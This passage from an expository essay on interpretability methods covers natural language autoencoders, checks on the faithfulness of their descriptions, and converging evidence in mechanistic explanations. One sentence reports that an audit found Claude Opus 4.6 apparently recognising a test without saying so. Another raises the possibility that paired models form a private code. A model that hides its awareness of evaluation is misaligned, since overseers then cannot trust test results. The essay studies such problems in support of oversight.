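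Modular addition also shows why good descriptions of units may not be enough to identify an algorithm. Researchers knew by 2023 that the units were sine waves but still disagreed about the algorithm in 2025. They also had to work out how the units' phases fit together and what the output weights did with the sum.

### Checking descriptions in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a typical tool for putting activity into words. It has two language models, one that turns a list of activations into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions showed the model apparently recognising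 a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods.

They had good reason to look for confirmation, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Several checks would help:

- Paraphrase the description. The two models might have developed a private code in which, say, word order carries the information. If so, a paraphrase with the same meaning would rebuild the activations much less well.
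- Ask a language model to write a description from the prompt alone. If it does as well, the description may be a sensible guess about the text rather than a report on the activity.
- Edit the description and put the rebuilt activations back into the model. For a navigating agent, changing "the goal is to the north" to "the goal is to the south" should reverse its route. Rebuilding from the unedited description should leave the route unchanged, since otherwise the rebuilding itself may be causing the effect.

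The last check is the most important because it tests whether the model uses what the description mentions. A description that passes still describes only a state, not the steps that follow. "The goal is to the north" could be accurate both for an agent that works out its moves by subtraction and for one that looks them up.

Tools that read out single concepts need similar checks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such tool partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readouts and filtering out spurious words. The improved tool identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably in their evaluations. But filtering can make the output look more sensible without making it more accurate, so researchers need to test the tool on cases where they already know the intermediate steps.

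### Several kinds of evidence

Vilas and colleagues propose that an explanation of a network should rest on converging lines of evidence and survive severe tests, meaning tests that a false explanation would probably fail. They suggest trying each method on systems whose design is known, and checking whether an explanation holds across different starting weights, training settings and kinds of input. They also ask researchers to use findings at each level to constrain the others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also propose a common five-dimension framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

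One kind of evidence may not be enough to establish what a layer does. Researchers had located layers of a language model that seemed to store particular facts. In a study that Vilas and colleagues cite, Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact didn't reliably show where to edit it, although one would expect edits to those layers to work best. The experiments that located the facts may have been sound, but the inference about what the layers do was incomplete.

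Agreement between methods is converging evidence only if the methods could have failed separately. For the clock and the pizza, the shape of the activity, the number of holes in that shape and the location of each unit's peak (its phase) all agree. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the phases determine the shape, so these results amount to roughly one piece of evidence about the first layer. Gradient symmetricity depends on the whole network, and it disagrees most with the other measurements. The more plausible reading is that the networks have similar first layers and differ in how they get from there to the answer. Counting each method as separate evidence would instead favor a single algorithm by three to one.

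For the vector account, a linear decoder and a search for directions are also closely related methods, since both fit a linear map to the same activations. Tracing how the policy network's weights combine the goal and position codes would be a much more independent check, and so would testing the agent's moves on new combinations of position and goal.
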